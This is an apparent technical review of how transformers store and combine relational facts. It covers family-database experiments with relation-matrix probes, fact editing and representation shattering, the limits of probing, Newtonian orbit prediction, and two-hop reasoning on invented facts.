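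The format of the text may also have helped. Each document lists one family's facts, and the researchers made 1,000 versions of each document with the sentences in random order. A model reading such a document often has to predict Curtis's name after Jacob's has appeared. The sentence "Curtis son Jacob" alone gives no such practice, and earlier experiments suggest that models need practice in producing the first entity. The documents for complete families also contain both a fact and its inverse, so a model can learn to reverse a fact it has just read. This explanation is an inference, since Kim and colleagues did not vary the format. The format cannot be enough by itself, because the models with weak weight decay trained on the same documents and failed.

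The next experiments compared models that scored below 40% on the missing parents with models that scored above 98%. Guessing at random among a family's three fathers or three mothers would be right a third of the time.

### Three ways to encode "husband"

If a network has learned what "husband" means in general, its hidden states for wives and their husbands should be related in the same way in every family. Kim and colleagues took each person's hidden state at the last word of the name and tested three possible relationships at each layer. In the formulas below, s is the subject's state, o is the object's state and r is the relation. The subscript ℓ marks the layer under test, and L marks the final layer.

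| Probe | Formula | Values that describe the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | o_L ≈ W_r s_ℓ + b_r | A matrix W_r and a vector b_r |
| Fixed offset | o_ℓ ≈ s_ℓ + v_r | A vector v_r |
| Relation matrix | s_ℓᵀ M_r o_ℓ ≈ 1 if the fact is true, 0 if it is false | A matrix M_r |

The linear map comes from work on pretrained models. According to *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), Hernandez and colleagues found that one such map per relation approximates well how a model gets from a subject to its object. Here o_L is the final-layer state just before the model writes the object's name, not the state of the name itself. To get W_r, Kim and colleagues calculated how much each number in the final state changes when each number in the subject's state changes slightly, averaged the resulting tables over ten examples, and multiplied the average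 by a scaling factor. They did not fit W_r to labelled answers. Using up to 500 examples did not improve the results.

The fixed offset is the simplest of the three. The researchers subtracted each wife's state from her husband's and averaged the differences. If the same shift turns every wife into her husband, adding it to Ann's state should give something close to Ben's. This is the form that TransE uses for databases, and it has a built-in weakness. Suppose Carl and Dora have the same mother, and let m be the offset for "mother":

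Carl + m = Ann

Dora + m = Ann

Both equations can hold exactly only if Carl and Dora have the same vector. In this database, the problem affects the father, mother, son and daughter relations, because siblings share their parents and couples share their children.

The relation matrix does not turn one person into another. It takes two people and returns a score for whether the relation holds between them, so it is called a bilinear probe: the score depends linearly on each of the two states. To fit M_r, Kim and colleagues used the 1,250 people in 125 complete families and minimised

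½ ‖X_r − A M_r Aᵀ‖² + (λ/2) ‖M_r‖²

Each row of A is one person's state. X_r is a table with a 1 for every pair of people in the relation and a 0 for every other pair. The second term penalises large entries in M_r. With 896 numbers in each state, M_r has about 800,000 entries, enough to fit many accidental patterns. It was therefore tested on 125 complete families whose members were not used to fit it.

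In the models that could supply missing parents, the matrix probe peaked above 95% in layers 6 to 9, while the linear and offset probes stayed near or below the one-in-three baseline. In the models that could not, none of the three probes worked well on average, though a few of these models had accurate linear maps for individual relations. In the successful models, the offset probe worked only for husband and wife and scored close to zero for the other six relations. The argument about shared parents explains four of those six failures, but it doesn't explain the failures for brother and sister, where each person has only one partner.

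The test families were complete, so the text had stated every fact the probe had to recover. The experiment therefore shows that successful models encode stated facts in a common form, but it does not show that the withheld parents can be read out in the same way. Only the models' answers show that they know the withheld parents.

### A matrix small enough to check by hand

A relation matrix has convenient properties when rules connect the relations. Suppose Ann's vector is (1, 0, 0), Ben's is (0, 1, 0) and Carl's is (0, 0, 1). Each matrix then has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and a 1 marks a true fact. In the table, the three digits in each cell are the entries in the columns for Ann, Ben and Carl.

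| Subject | Husband | Husband, transposed | Mother | Mother × husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Ben | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Carl | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 |

The husband matrix has a single 1, in Ann's row and Ben's column. Transposing it swaps rows and columns, which moves the 1 to Ben's row and Ann's column. This entry represents the fact that Ben's wife is Ann, so the transposed matrix represents "wife".

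Multiplying the mother matrix by the husband matrix gives the father matrix. Carl's row in the mother matrix has a 1 under Ann, the bridge entity, so the multiplication selects Ann's row from the husband matrix. That row has a 1 under Ben, so the product has a 1 in Carl's row and Ben's column. This entry means that Carl's father is Ben, but it doesn't identify Ann.

The order of multiplication matters. Husband × mother gives only zeros here, because Ann's husband is Ben and the database lists no mother for Ben. Kim and colleagues write the product with the husband matrix first, but under their scoring formula, sᵀ M o, the mother matrix must come first.

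Their composition test used four such products: husband of mother for father, wife of father for mother, sister of son for daughter, and brother of daughter for son. Their inversion test used the transposes of the husband, wife, brother and sister matrices. Accuracy on both tests was high in the successful models, peaking in layers 6 to 9, and low throughout in the other models.

The inversion test adds less than it appears to. Transposing a matrix and exchanging the two people never changes the score:

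s_Annᵀ M o_Ben = o_Benᵀ Mᵀ s_Ann

A matrix that scores true marriages near 1 and false ones near 0 will pass the inversion test when transposed, regardless of what the network encodes about wives. In the complete families, the table of wife facts is exactly the transpose of the table of husband facts, so fitting a matrix for "wife" with the same penalty λ must return the transposed husband matrix. Passing the inversion test follows from the success of the matrix probe and is not separate evidence for it.

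The composition test can fail even when each matrix works alone. The product gives the right father only if the husband matrix responds to the vector that the mother matrix selects for Ann, and does not respond the same way to other people's vectors. The states of different people therefore have to be fairly distinct, and the relation matrices have to treat a person the same way as object and as subject. The simple vectors above satisfy these conditions by construction, but real hidden states may not, so the success of the products is informative.

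Neither test covers the step that the models had to learn for the incomplete families, which was to get from a child back to a parent. The algebra allows such a step. If Carl is the son of both Ann and Ben, the son matrix has a 1 in Carl's column for each of them, and its transpose has 1 1 0 in Carl's row. That identifies his parents but not which one is his father. Multiplying by the husband matrix adds Ann's row, 0 1 0, to Ben's row, 0 0 0, and leaves only Ben:

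(son)ᵀ × husband = father of a son

Kim and colleagues did not report this product, which would have been the closest match to what their models do. Fitting the matrices on complete families and testing their product on incomplete ones would also have shown whether the withheld fathers can be read from the hidden states.

### Relation matrices in other networks

In the tiny example each person has a separate number, but the probe worked on families it had not been fitted to, which a table of names could not do. The states must therefore encode family and role in a way that carries over between families. The names probably make this easier, because everyone in a family shares a middle name and surname, as in "Emily Scott Wall" and "Curtis Scott Wall". A matrix can identify members of the same family by comparing the parts of their states that encode the shared name, and then has to match only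 the roles and first names.

A good score from a relation matrix does not prove that the network uses one. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) finds that its networks relate entities mainly through a fixed offset, yet a matrix probe fitted to the same networks' entity vectors still recognised related pairs with 81.1% accuracy. During training, moving along the offset direction affected the matrix's score less and less, so the offset and the matrix capture partly different aspects of the same vectors.

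Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models contain relation matrices, and doubt that such models encode all their knowledge in one form. The closest evidence so far is discouraging, although it concerns relations between words rather than facts about people. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) fitted matrix probes to LLaMA-3.1-8B, a next-token model, ModernBERT, a masked model, and LLaDA, a masked diffusion model. The six relations included "a robin is a kind of bird", "a leg is part of a body", synonyms and opposites. No word appeared in both the training and the test data, and the score of a probe trained on random vectors was subtracted so that learning which relations were common would not raise the result.

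No score for any of the six relations exceeded 0.27, where 1 is perfect. Cao and colleagues also tested inversion by swapping the two words. A probe that labels the pair "robin, bird" correctly should give the reverse label to "bird, robin". The best score for getting both right was 0.18, again after subtracting the random control. For chains, they trained the probe only on direct links, such as robin to bird and bird to animal, and tested it on indirect ones, such as robin to animal. LLaMA's scores were low even for short chains, fell as the chains grew longer, and dropped below the random control at nine links.

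These results do not rule out relation matrices in pretrained models. The scores come from the final layer (an appendix covers other layers), whereas Kim and colleagues' probe worked best in the middle layers. The words also came from different sentences, so their hidden states reflected those contexts as well as the words' meanings. Still, the strong result on families does not seem to carry over automatically to a model trained on ordinary text.

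### Changing Ann's husband

The probes show what an investigator can read from a state. To test whether the structure affects the model's answers, Kim and colleagues changed one fact and checked what else changed. Suppose the model has learned that Ann's husband is Ben, and a researcher trains it on the single sentence "Ann husband Ned". In this database four kinds of fact should follow:

- Ned's wife is Ann.
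- The father of Ann's children is Ned.
- Ned's son is Carl.
- Ned's daughter is Dora.

All but the first would be wrong in real life, where a second husband does not become the father of the first husband's children. But the rules of this database have no exceptions, so the researchers can score how far an edit spreads.

The researchers made 50 such changes to each model, one at a time, always replacing the husband with a person who had the same family name but a different first name. They trained only the output weights of the MLP in one layer and stopped once the model had nearly learned the new sentence. They repeated the procedure for each of the 12 layers.

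All the models learned the new fact almost perfectly. The models that had inferred missing parents also updated the connected facts in most cases, while the others almost never did. The successful models also retained unrelated facts better, such as who Carl's sister is.

This is the strongest evidence in the study. The new sentence trains the model to produce Ned from Ann, but not Ann from Ned. When GPT-3 learned facts about fictitious celebrities in one direction, the same kind of training did not help it answer the reverse question. Here, changing one direction changed the other, which suggests that the network uses one record for both. The researchers did not report whether the models stopped naming Ann as the wife of Ben, her former husband. Evidence that they had stopped would strengthen the result, because a model could in principle add the new marriage without removing the old one.

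Across the models, the accuracy of the matrix probe predicted how well an edit spread, with R² = 0.939. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.) Probe accuracy and edit spread were both measured at each model's best layer. The correlation does not show that the matrix structure causes the spread. Some models learned to infer parents and others did not, and anything that separates these two groups would produce a high R². Weight decay, for instance, might separately lead to both the structure and the consistent edits.

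Editing worked best in layers 1 to 4, but the matrix probe worked best in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit must happen while the network is still building its representation of a person, so that later layers receive the changed version. They also suspect that particular attention heads implement the relation matrices, since attention also compares pairs of words with a bilinear formula. They have not tested this, but one could disable the heads that best match a fitted matrix and see whether the model still infers missing parents.

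### Edits that damage facts nobody edited

Changing a record that serves many facts can also do harm. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) found this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a database of 2,048 entities placed in three different random circular orders. Each relation links an entity to the entity one to four places away, clockwise or anticlockwise, in one of these orders, which gives 24 relations. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next token in random walks through the database, where each step from one entity to the next followed one relation or a pair of relations.

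For many pairs of inverse facts, the text stated only one direction. It might say that the clockwise neighbour of entity 3 is 4, but never that the anticlockwise neighbour of 4 is 3. The network supplied the missing inverses with 94% to 99% accuracy in the three orders, almost exactly as well as it recalled the stated facts. On unseen pairs of relations, accuracy was between 79% and 94%. The network may have inferred the inverses from other facts rather than by reversing the stated ones, because the database is highly redundant. For example, going four places anticlockwise and then three places clockwise also leads one place anticlockwise. As with the stored ages in the previous section, an entity's position on each ring determines every answer about it. When Nishi and colleagues plotted the hidden states, the entities lay on rings in the right order.

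This network probably could not have memorised the facts one by one. Its hidden states have only 24 numbers, so it has on the order of 100,000 weights, while the 49,152 possible single facts amount to more than 500,000 bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of two bits per weight, it would run out of capacity well before storing them all. This limit may have had the same effect here as strong weight decay had for the families.

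They then edited the trained network with ROME, a widely used method for changing one fact in a language model. ROME treats an MLP layer as a memory in which a vector k for the subject retrieves a vector v for the answer, through a weight matrix W. To replace the answer with a new one, v*, it changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v* − W k) uᵀ, with u chosen so that uᵀk = 1

For the edited subject, this gives W′k = v*, as intended. For any other entity, with vector k′, it gives

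W′k′ = W k′ + (v* − W k)(uᵀk′)

The second term is an unwanted change that grows with the difference between the new and old answers and with the overlap uᵀk′ between the two entities. ROME chooses u to keep typical overlaps small, but when 2,048 entities share so few dimensions, the overlaps can hardly all be zero.

The experiments fit this formula. Nishi and colleagues replaced correct answers with wrong ones at different distances around the ring, with 25 edits per distance. For each edit, one circular order contained the edited fact and another contained facts that the method was set to preserve. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the remaining order, which was unrelated to the edit.

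| Places between old and new answer | Stated facts | Missing inverses | Pairs of relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −6.7 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −67.3 | −74.9 |
| 3 | −76.1 | −76.3 | −81.4 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −78.2 | −80.6 |

Moving an answer by one place did little harm, but moving it by two destroyed most of what the network knew, including facts about unrelated orders. Even edits that corrected a mistake the network had made in training lowered its accuracy on stated facts by about 22 points on average.

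The researchers call the cause representation shattering. To measure it, they recorded the distances between the hidden states of all pairs of entities before and after an edit, in two tables D₀ and D*, and computed

R = ‖D* − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

R was about twelve times larger for two-place edits than for one-place edits on the unrelated order. In a comparison of corrective edits, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss. Three later editing methods (MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET) distorted the states less and did less damage, but four-place edits still lowered accuracy on stated facts in the unrelated order by 53 to 70 points.

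A similar effect appeared in the pretrained model Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers used MEMIT to teach it wrong answers about which month comes a given number of months after another. As the wrong answers went from one month off to three, the ring of months in the hidden states gradually lost its shape, and the model did worse on a general reasoning test.

Kim and colleagues' edits also changed related facts correctly, while Nishi and colleagues' edits damaged other facts. The databases probably explain part of the difference. Giving Ann a new husband contradicts a few facts about one household. On a ring, giving entity 3 a new neighbour contradicts what the network has learned about the positions of 2, 4, 5 and others, and no arrangement of the entities satisfies both the new fact and the old ones. The methods also differed, since Kim and colleagues trained one layer of a network whose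 states are 37 times as wide as Nishi and colleagues', and they report results for the best layer. In both cases, though, the edited fact was not stored separately from other facts.

### One record or two

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the network stores a fact once and reads it in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded from difference vectors that networks which answer reversed questions store a fact and its reverse separately. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the classifier in the second study looked for a consistent linear difference between a fact and its reverse, which a relation matrix need not produce.

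A small example shows why. Let Ann, Ben, Eve and Finn have the vectors (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1). A single husband matrix, with a 1 for Ann and Ben and a 1 for Eve and Finn, describes both marriages, and its transpose describes both in reverse. Now suppose that the state from which the network answers is simply the vector of the answer. The difference between "Ann husband" and its reverse, "Ben wife", is then

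Ben − Ann = (−1, 1, 0, 0)

For the other couple it is

Finn − Eve = (0, 0, −1, 1)

These two differences are perpendicular, so learning one couple's difference doesn't help to recognise the other's. A classifier that looks for a common pattern of reversal would find none, even though one matrix connects every fact with its reverse. Kim and colleagues saw this problem in their own probes, where a fixed offset failed for six of the eight relations in the models whose relation matrix exceeded 95%.

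The two teams also examined different hidden states. Kim and colleagues used the state of a person's name, while Coda-Forno and colleagues used the state just before the answer, which differs between the two directions in any case, so the two measurements don't contradict each other.

Even so, the networks may really have stored their facts differently. The two sets of models had little in common, as the table shows. Coda-Forno and colleagues followed the set-up of Lampinen and colleagues for the database they trained on from scratch.

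| | Kim and colleagues | Coda-Forno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Next-token prediction | Masked training, or next-token prediction after a masked copy |
| Weight decay | Inverses learned only at 1.0 or more | None listed |
| Names | Three parts, two of them shared by the family | One token each, with nothing shared |
| Structure | Families of ten, all with the same shape | 1,000 entities and 20 relations, without families |
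| Text around each fact | All the family's other stated facts | Random tokens, sometimes the reverse fact |

Weight decay and shared surnames may explain the different findings, but this is an untested inference. Storing 20,000 facts once instead of twice would save space in the second design too, but without a penalty on large weights, training does less to favour compact storage. Masked training also covers both directions, so the network can learn each one separately. In the family data, by contrast, the same eight relations connect people in the same way 1,000 times, and a common surname shows which people belong together, so a single shared structure is worth learning.

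Nishi and colleagues' network is a partial counterexample. It produced the missing inverses even though its entities were single tokens with no shared names and its listed training settings include no weight decay. Neither shared names nor weight decay can therefore be necessary in general. But the network was very small and its database very regular, both of which favor a compact solution even without those features. The researchers also did not test whether the network held relation matrices.

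The editing experiment would be a better test of this disagreement than another probe. A researcher could take one of the masked networks that answers reversed questions, change "A > B" to "A > C" without making the network predict A, and then ask it to complete "C <". The answer should become A if the network stores both directions of the relation as one entry, and stay the same if it stores them separately.

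## What a probe can show about a rule

Probes have so far recovered mostly facts that the training text stated. Kim and colleagues came closest to reading a rule when they multiplied the mother and husband matrices and found that the product identified fathers. They did not probe for the parents that the text had withheld.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained model, so a high score may reflect what it learned from its labelled examples and not what the network encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this by giving the probe a control task alongside the real one, with the same inputs and possible outputs but randomly chosen answers.

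Suppose a probe learns to label words by part of speech from a language model's hidden states. For the control task, the researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary one random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb and "run" as a preposition. The language model cannot have encoded these labels, because the researcher made them up after its training. A probe that learns them anyway has used the hidden states only to recognise each word and has memorised the label that goes with it.

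Hewitt and Liang ran such tests on ELMo, an early language model. They call the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Task | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | Part of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Bilinear | Which word each word depends on | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |

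The neural network did no better than the linear probe on the real labels but memorised random labels far more easily, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The bilinear probe, which has the same form as the relation matrices of Kim and colleagues, could also memorise a great deal.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task of this kind is not much like language. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best possible solution is to memorise each word's label.

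Kim and colleagues avoided most of this problem by testing the probe on people who were not in its training data. First names came from fixed lists and recurred across families, but Emilys in different families had different husbands, so memorising couples would not help. A probe that had learned the task from names should also have worked on the models that could not infer missing parents, but the matrix probe did not.

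A probe can also succeed because the answer was already in the network's input. In *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?*, Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that fills in hidden cells in databases of linked tables. They probed it for properties such as which table a cell belongs to and how many links its row has. The probes scored near the maximum even on an untrained network, and training improved the scores by less than 0.014. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so information from the input can survive to the last layer without the network using it. In the family database, a probe for "these two people are related" could succeed by comparing surnames. Dubey and colleagues recommend probing for something that is missing from the input at that position, so that the network has to work it out from other rows.

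### Information the network does not use

A network may not use information that is present in its hidden states. In the chaining experiments, the bridge entity was readable long before it affected the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a more striking example from a task with about 50 possible answers. When the model answered wrongly, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

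*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests whether the features a probe uses also affect the model's output. The researchers broke hidden states into separate features and removed some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. Many features with large probe weights therefore seem to be by-products of the computation.

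*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. A probe could read the count from the last layer's hidden states at the objects' positions, but replacing those states did not change the model's answer. Replacing the states in middle layers did change it, even though the probe could recover little about the count there. Choosing layers by probe accuracy would therefore have missed the ones that affected the answer.

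### What a failed probe rules out

A failed probe shows only that it could not find the kind of information it was built to detect, given the examples it had. If Kim and colleagues had tried only the fixed-offset probe, they would have missed most of what the matrix probe found. The matrix probe also underfitted when they gave it too few examples, so with a smaller sample they might have concluded that their models had no relation matrices.

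Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, reversed an earlier negative result. Hernandez and colleagues had estimated a linear map from a few examples and reported that a pretrained model's hidden state for a subject does not linearly encode the answer's output vector, which the model uses to score that word as its next prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear probe on many more examples, scored it by the direction of the vectors and not their length, and found the encoding in all five language models they tested. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank of the right word among the whole vocabulary, averaged over the models, was 0.69 for facts about people and lowest for films, at 0.44. The probe had not seen the test subjects, though the models had presumably read about them.

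### Reading out the withheld parents

Kim and colleagues probed only complete families, and their appendix reports no test on the 500 incomplete ones. They also edited only complete families, so the way their edits spread shows that linked facts change together in families the model had read about in full.

To test for the withheld facts, a researcher could fit the father and mother matrices on complete families as before and apply them to incomplete ones. In the Wall family, the text says that Curtis's son is Jacob but never names Jacob's father. The researcher would give the model each name on its own, so that no surrounding sentence could reveal the answer, and compute

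score(x) = s_Jacobᵀ M_father o_x

for every member x of the family. Curtis should score highest, ahead of the other two fathers in the family, Cody and Jacob himself. The 500 incomplete families provide 6,000 withheld facts to test.

A high score would need a further check, because the probe, rather than the network, might be inferring the missing parents. In the complete families, every father fact has a matching son or daughter fact, so the fitted matrix could work by finding the man whose stated children include Jacob. Running the same test on a model that cannot name the missing parents would help to separate the two explanations. The best comparison would be a model, or an earlier saved version of the same model, that answers wrongly about the parents but whose stated facts the matrix probe can read. In the models that failed, the probe could not read even the stated facts, so another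 failure there would not be very informative.

A probe that is not trained on the answers cannot draw the inference itself. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) used such a probe on networks that decide whether a conclusion follows from facts and rules in the prompt. The study aligned the networks' middle-layer states with their output space, read off whether each intermediate statement was provable, and checked the readings against a logic program. The readings were more accurate in networks with more layers. These conclusions were unstated, but they followed from the prompt, not from facts stored in the weights.

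For stored facts, the nearest result comes from Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained transformers to memorise the links of a fixed graph and compared two ways in which a network might store them:

- Separate storage: score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)
- Geometric storage: score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

Here Φ(u) is the vector for entity u. In separate storage, the vectors are unrelated to one another and the matrix W lists the stated links, much like the small husband matrix in the previous section. In geometric storage, the vectors themselves hold the links, and entities a few links apart end up with related vectors even if they never appeared together in training. The researchers found geometric storage in their networks, even when they trained on single links alone, with no questions about longer paths.

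An investigator can therefore read some connections that the text never stated, but the links in this graph have no names. The vectors might show that Carl and Ben are two steps apart, but not that Ben is Carl's father. Similarly, the line of ranks that Singh found in networks trained on neighbouring pairs shows the order of items never compared in the text. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also warn that geometric storage may suggest false associations.

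### Evidence from weakest to strongest

The table orders the evidence by how much it reveals about a rule inside the network. Each kind leaves some other explanation open.

| Evidence | Example from the family database | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about withheld facts | The model names Curtis as Jacob's father | A shortcut or a lucky guess within the family |
| A probe recovers stated facts | A matrix identifies husbands in complete families | The network stored each fact without any rule |
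| A probe recovers withheld facts | A matrix identifies Jacob's father | The probe drew the inference, or the network does not use the information |
| Matrices combine as the rule requires | Mother × husband identifies fathers | The structure is readable but unused |
| An intervention changes the implied facts | Giving Ann a new husband changes her children's father | The intervention changed something else as well |

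Kim and colleagues have every kind of evidence except the third. The product of matrices ranks above a fitted probe because it was fitted without any examples of fathers, so it could not have learned the answer from them. The transposed matrices do not count in the same way, since they had to pass their test. Correct answers come first in the table only because they reveal nothing about how the network is organised. They are still the best evidence that a model can apply a rule at all, and decoding stated facts cannot replace them.

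Ravfogel and colleagues carried out an unusually clear intervention on a one-layer network that had memorised random facts about 4,096 subjects. For each relation r they fitted a linear map W_r from a subject's vector s to the vector a_r of its answer:

s W_r ≈ a_r

The maps worked almost perfectly on subjects left out of the fitting. When the researchers kept the subject vectors at their random starting values during training, accuracy fell to chance, so the trained vectors had encoded the facts. The researchers then froze the network and invented a new set of facts. They solved the same equations in reverse to find subject vectors that would encode the new answers, and put these vectors into the network. Without retraining, it answered many questions about the new facts correctly. The frozen layers must therefore contain a general procedure for picking out the answer to a given relation,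 separate from the facts themselves.

This shows a reusable lookup, not a rule that connects relations. A similar experiment could test for a rule by building states that encode only that one member of an invented family is another's son, then checking whether the frozen upper layers output the son's father.

Interventions can mislead too. Under one common method, a network counts as carrying out an algorithm if changing certain hidden states has the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm, which requires a map between states and steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. With a flexible enough map, a researcher could appear to show that a network finds fathers through mothers even if it doesn't. The editing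 test does not have this weakness because it needs no map.

### Teaching a model something new to see how it generalises

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use an "inductive bias probe", which trains a model a little further on a small amount of new data and tests how it extends what it has learned to new cases. The probe does not examine the model's hidden states. Many patterns fit any small set of examples, so the pattern the model's predictions follow shows which features of the data it gives weight to.

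One of their tests concerns an agent that moves along a line of five positions. The training text lists only its moves: left, right or stay. Starting from position 1, the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model on 100 examples of sequences and their labels. A model that keeps track of position should then give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels and measured two things, where m(x) is the model's label for sequence x:

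Respecting position = P(m(x) = m(x′)), for sequences that end in the same place

Distinguishing position = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), for sequences that end in different places

Both measures are needed because a model that always output 1 would get a perfect score on the first. After rescaling, a score of 0 is no better than an uninformed model's, and 1 is perfect. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top-ranked move during ordinary prediction was always legal.

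Pretraining on records of the board game Othello did not help the transformer, which scored 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for the same network without pretraining. Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. To predict the next legal move, a model needs to know only which moves are legal.

In the family database, one could teach a model an invented word for "mother's husband" using a handful of children and check whether it applies the word correctly to the other children. A failure would not prove that the model lacks the rule, because it might encode the rule in a form that brief training does not use. Like ordinary probes, this method can only test rules that the researcher proposes.

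### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

The best-known result of the inductive bias probe concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

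F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r the distance between them. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave the model the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the others were poor. A simple method that used the true positions, velocities and masses did well with the same data.

They also trained the model on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). They conclude that the model had built separate rules of thumb for different parts of the data instead of one law.

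The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look. Whatever the mass, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) stays between 0.54 and 1 and does not depend on distance, while the real force varies greatly with distance. A search program might well return such a formula when it finds no pattern, so the five results may reflect noise more than five different laws. The question itself is also a problem, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier star, so the model can learn almost nothing from the orbits about one of the masses in the formula. Further tests by Vafa and colleagues partly address this. In systems of two bodies with similar masses, where the motion depends on both masses, the formula was still wrong. In the test on our own solar system, they had rescaled the forces in each orbit, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, and the predictions were poor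 there too.

### Why a short context favoured Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the transformer was trained. They argue that the original model could not even represent distance well. Vafa and colleagues had divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

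The network still did not learn forces accurately until the researchers also shortened its context, the number of past positions it could see. They probed the network for the force and for the shape of the orbit, which Kepler described as an ellipse before Newton explained it.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
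| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue it. With two, it has too little of the path to do that. The equation of motion shows what it must compute instead. Over a short time step Δt, the positions r of a planet around a fixed star satisfy approximately

r_{i+1} − 2r_i + r_{i−1} ≈ −(Δt)² GM r_i / |r_i|³

The right-hand side is the star's pull multiplied by the square of the time step. A network given only r_i and r_{i−1} must compute this pull in some form to predict r_{i+1} correctly.

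The same equation limits what the probe can show. Its left-hand side is a simple sum of three positions, two that the network receives and one that it must predict. If a hidden state contains all three, a linear probe can recover the force from them even if the network does not represent force as a separate quantity. Part of the 0.999 score may therefore come from accurate prediction alone. At the step size used, the equation is only rough for planets that pass close to the star, so it probably does not account for the whole score.

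Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so they have not shown that their network would use Newton's law when learning a new task. Their solar systems were also simpler because every star had the same mass, so two positions were enough to determine the next. Star masses vary in the data of Vafa and colleagues, so a network would need at least a third position to tell how strongly a star pulls.

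Their result does show that training conditions can determine which regularity a network encodes. The force was the same in both experiments, but only the network with the short context needed it to make its predictions. The network with the long context also predicted future positions more accurately, so choosing the model with the lowest error would have meant choosing the one that encoded the ellipse. Finding no trace of a rule in one network therefore doesn't show that a network trained under other conditions would lack it too.

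Dubey and colleagues found a similar dependence in databases. They trained four copies of the same network on four collections of synthetic databases. Information from linked rows in other tables clearly helped to predict a hidden cell in only one collection, where it raised the median R² by 0.072, compared with 0.009 or less in the others. When they scrambled the links in a real database, the errors of the networks trained on the other three collections rose by 3% to 6%, about as much as an untrained network's, while the error of the network trained on that one collection rose by 84%. On another real database, scrambling the links improved this network's predictions, because the relations it had learned to rely on did not fit the new data. The study does not prove that the training data caused this reliance on relations, because the collections differed in other ways and the researchers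 trained only one network on each.

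## Invented facts taught to an already trained language model

Unlike a network trained from scratch, a pretrained model has already learned words such as "mother" and "husband" and been trained on many sentences that draw conclusions from them. Researchers can fine-tune such a model on a few hundred invented facts, then test whether it combines them with each other or with what it learned before. They know which invented facts they trained the model on, but not everything it learned earlier.

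### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about an invented saga. One training document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in Showing. The two-hop question is which city Russ's spouse was born in.

The training text included 693 such pairs of facts and worded each fact 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, it also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with the intermediate step written out and without it. The researchers tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

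The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance. The two open models gave the correct city no higher probability than a city taken from a different question, so they showed no sign of partial knowledge either.

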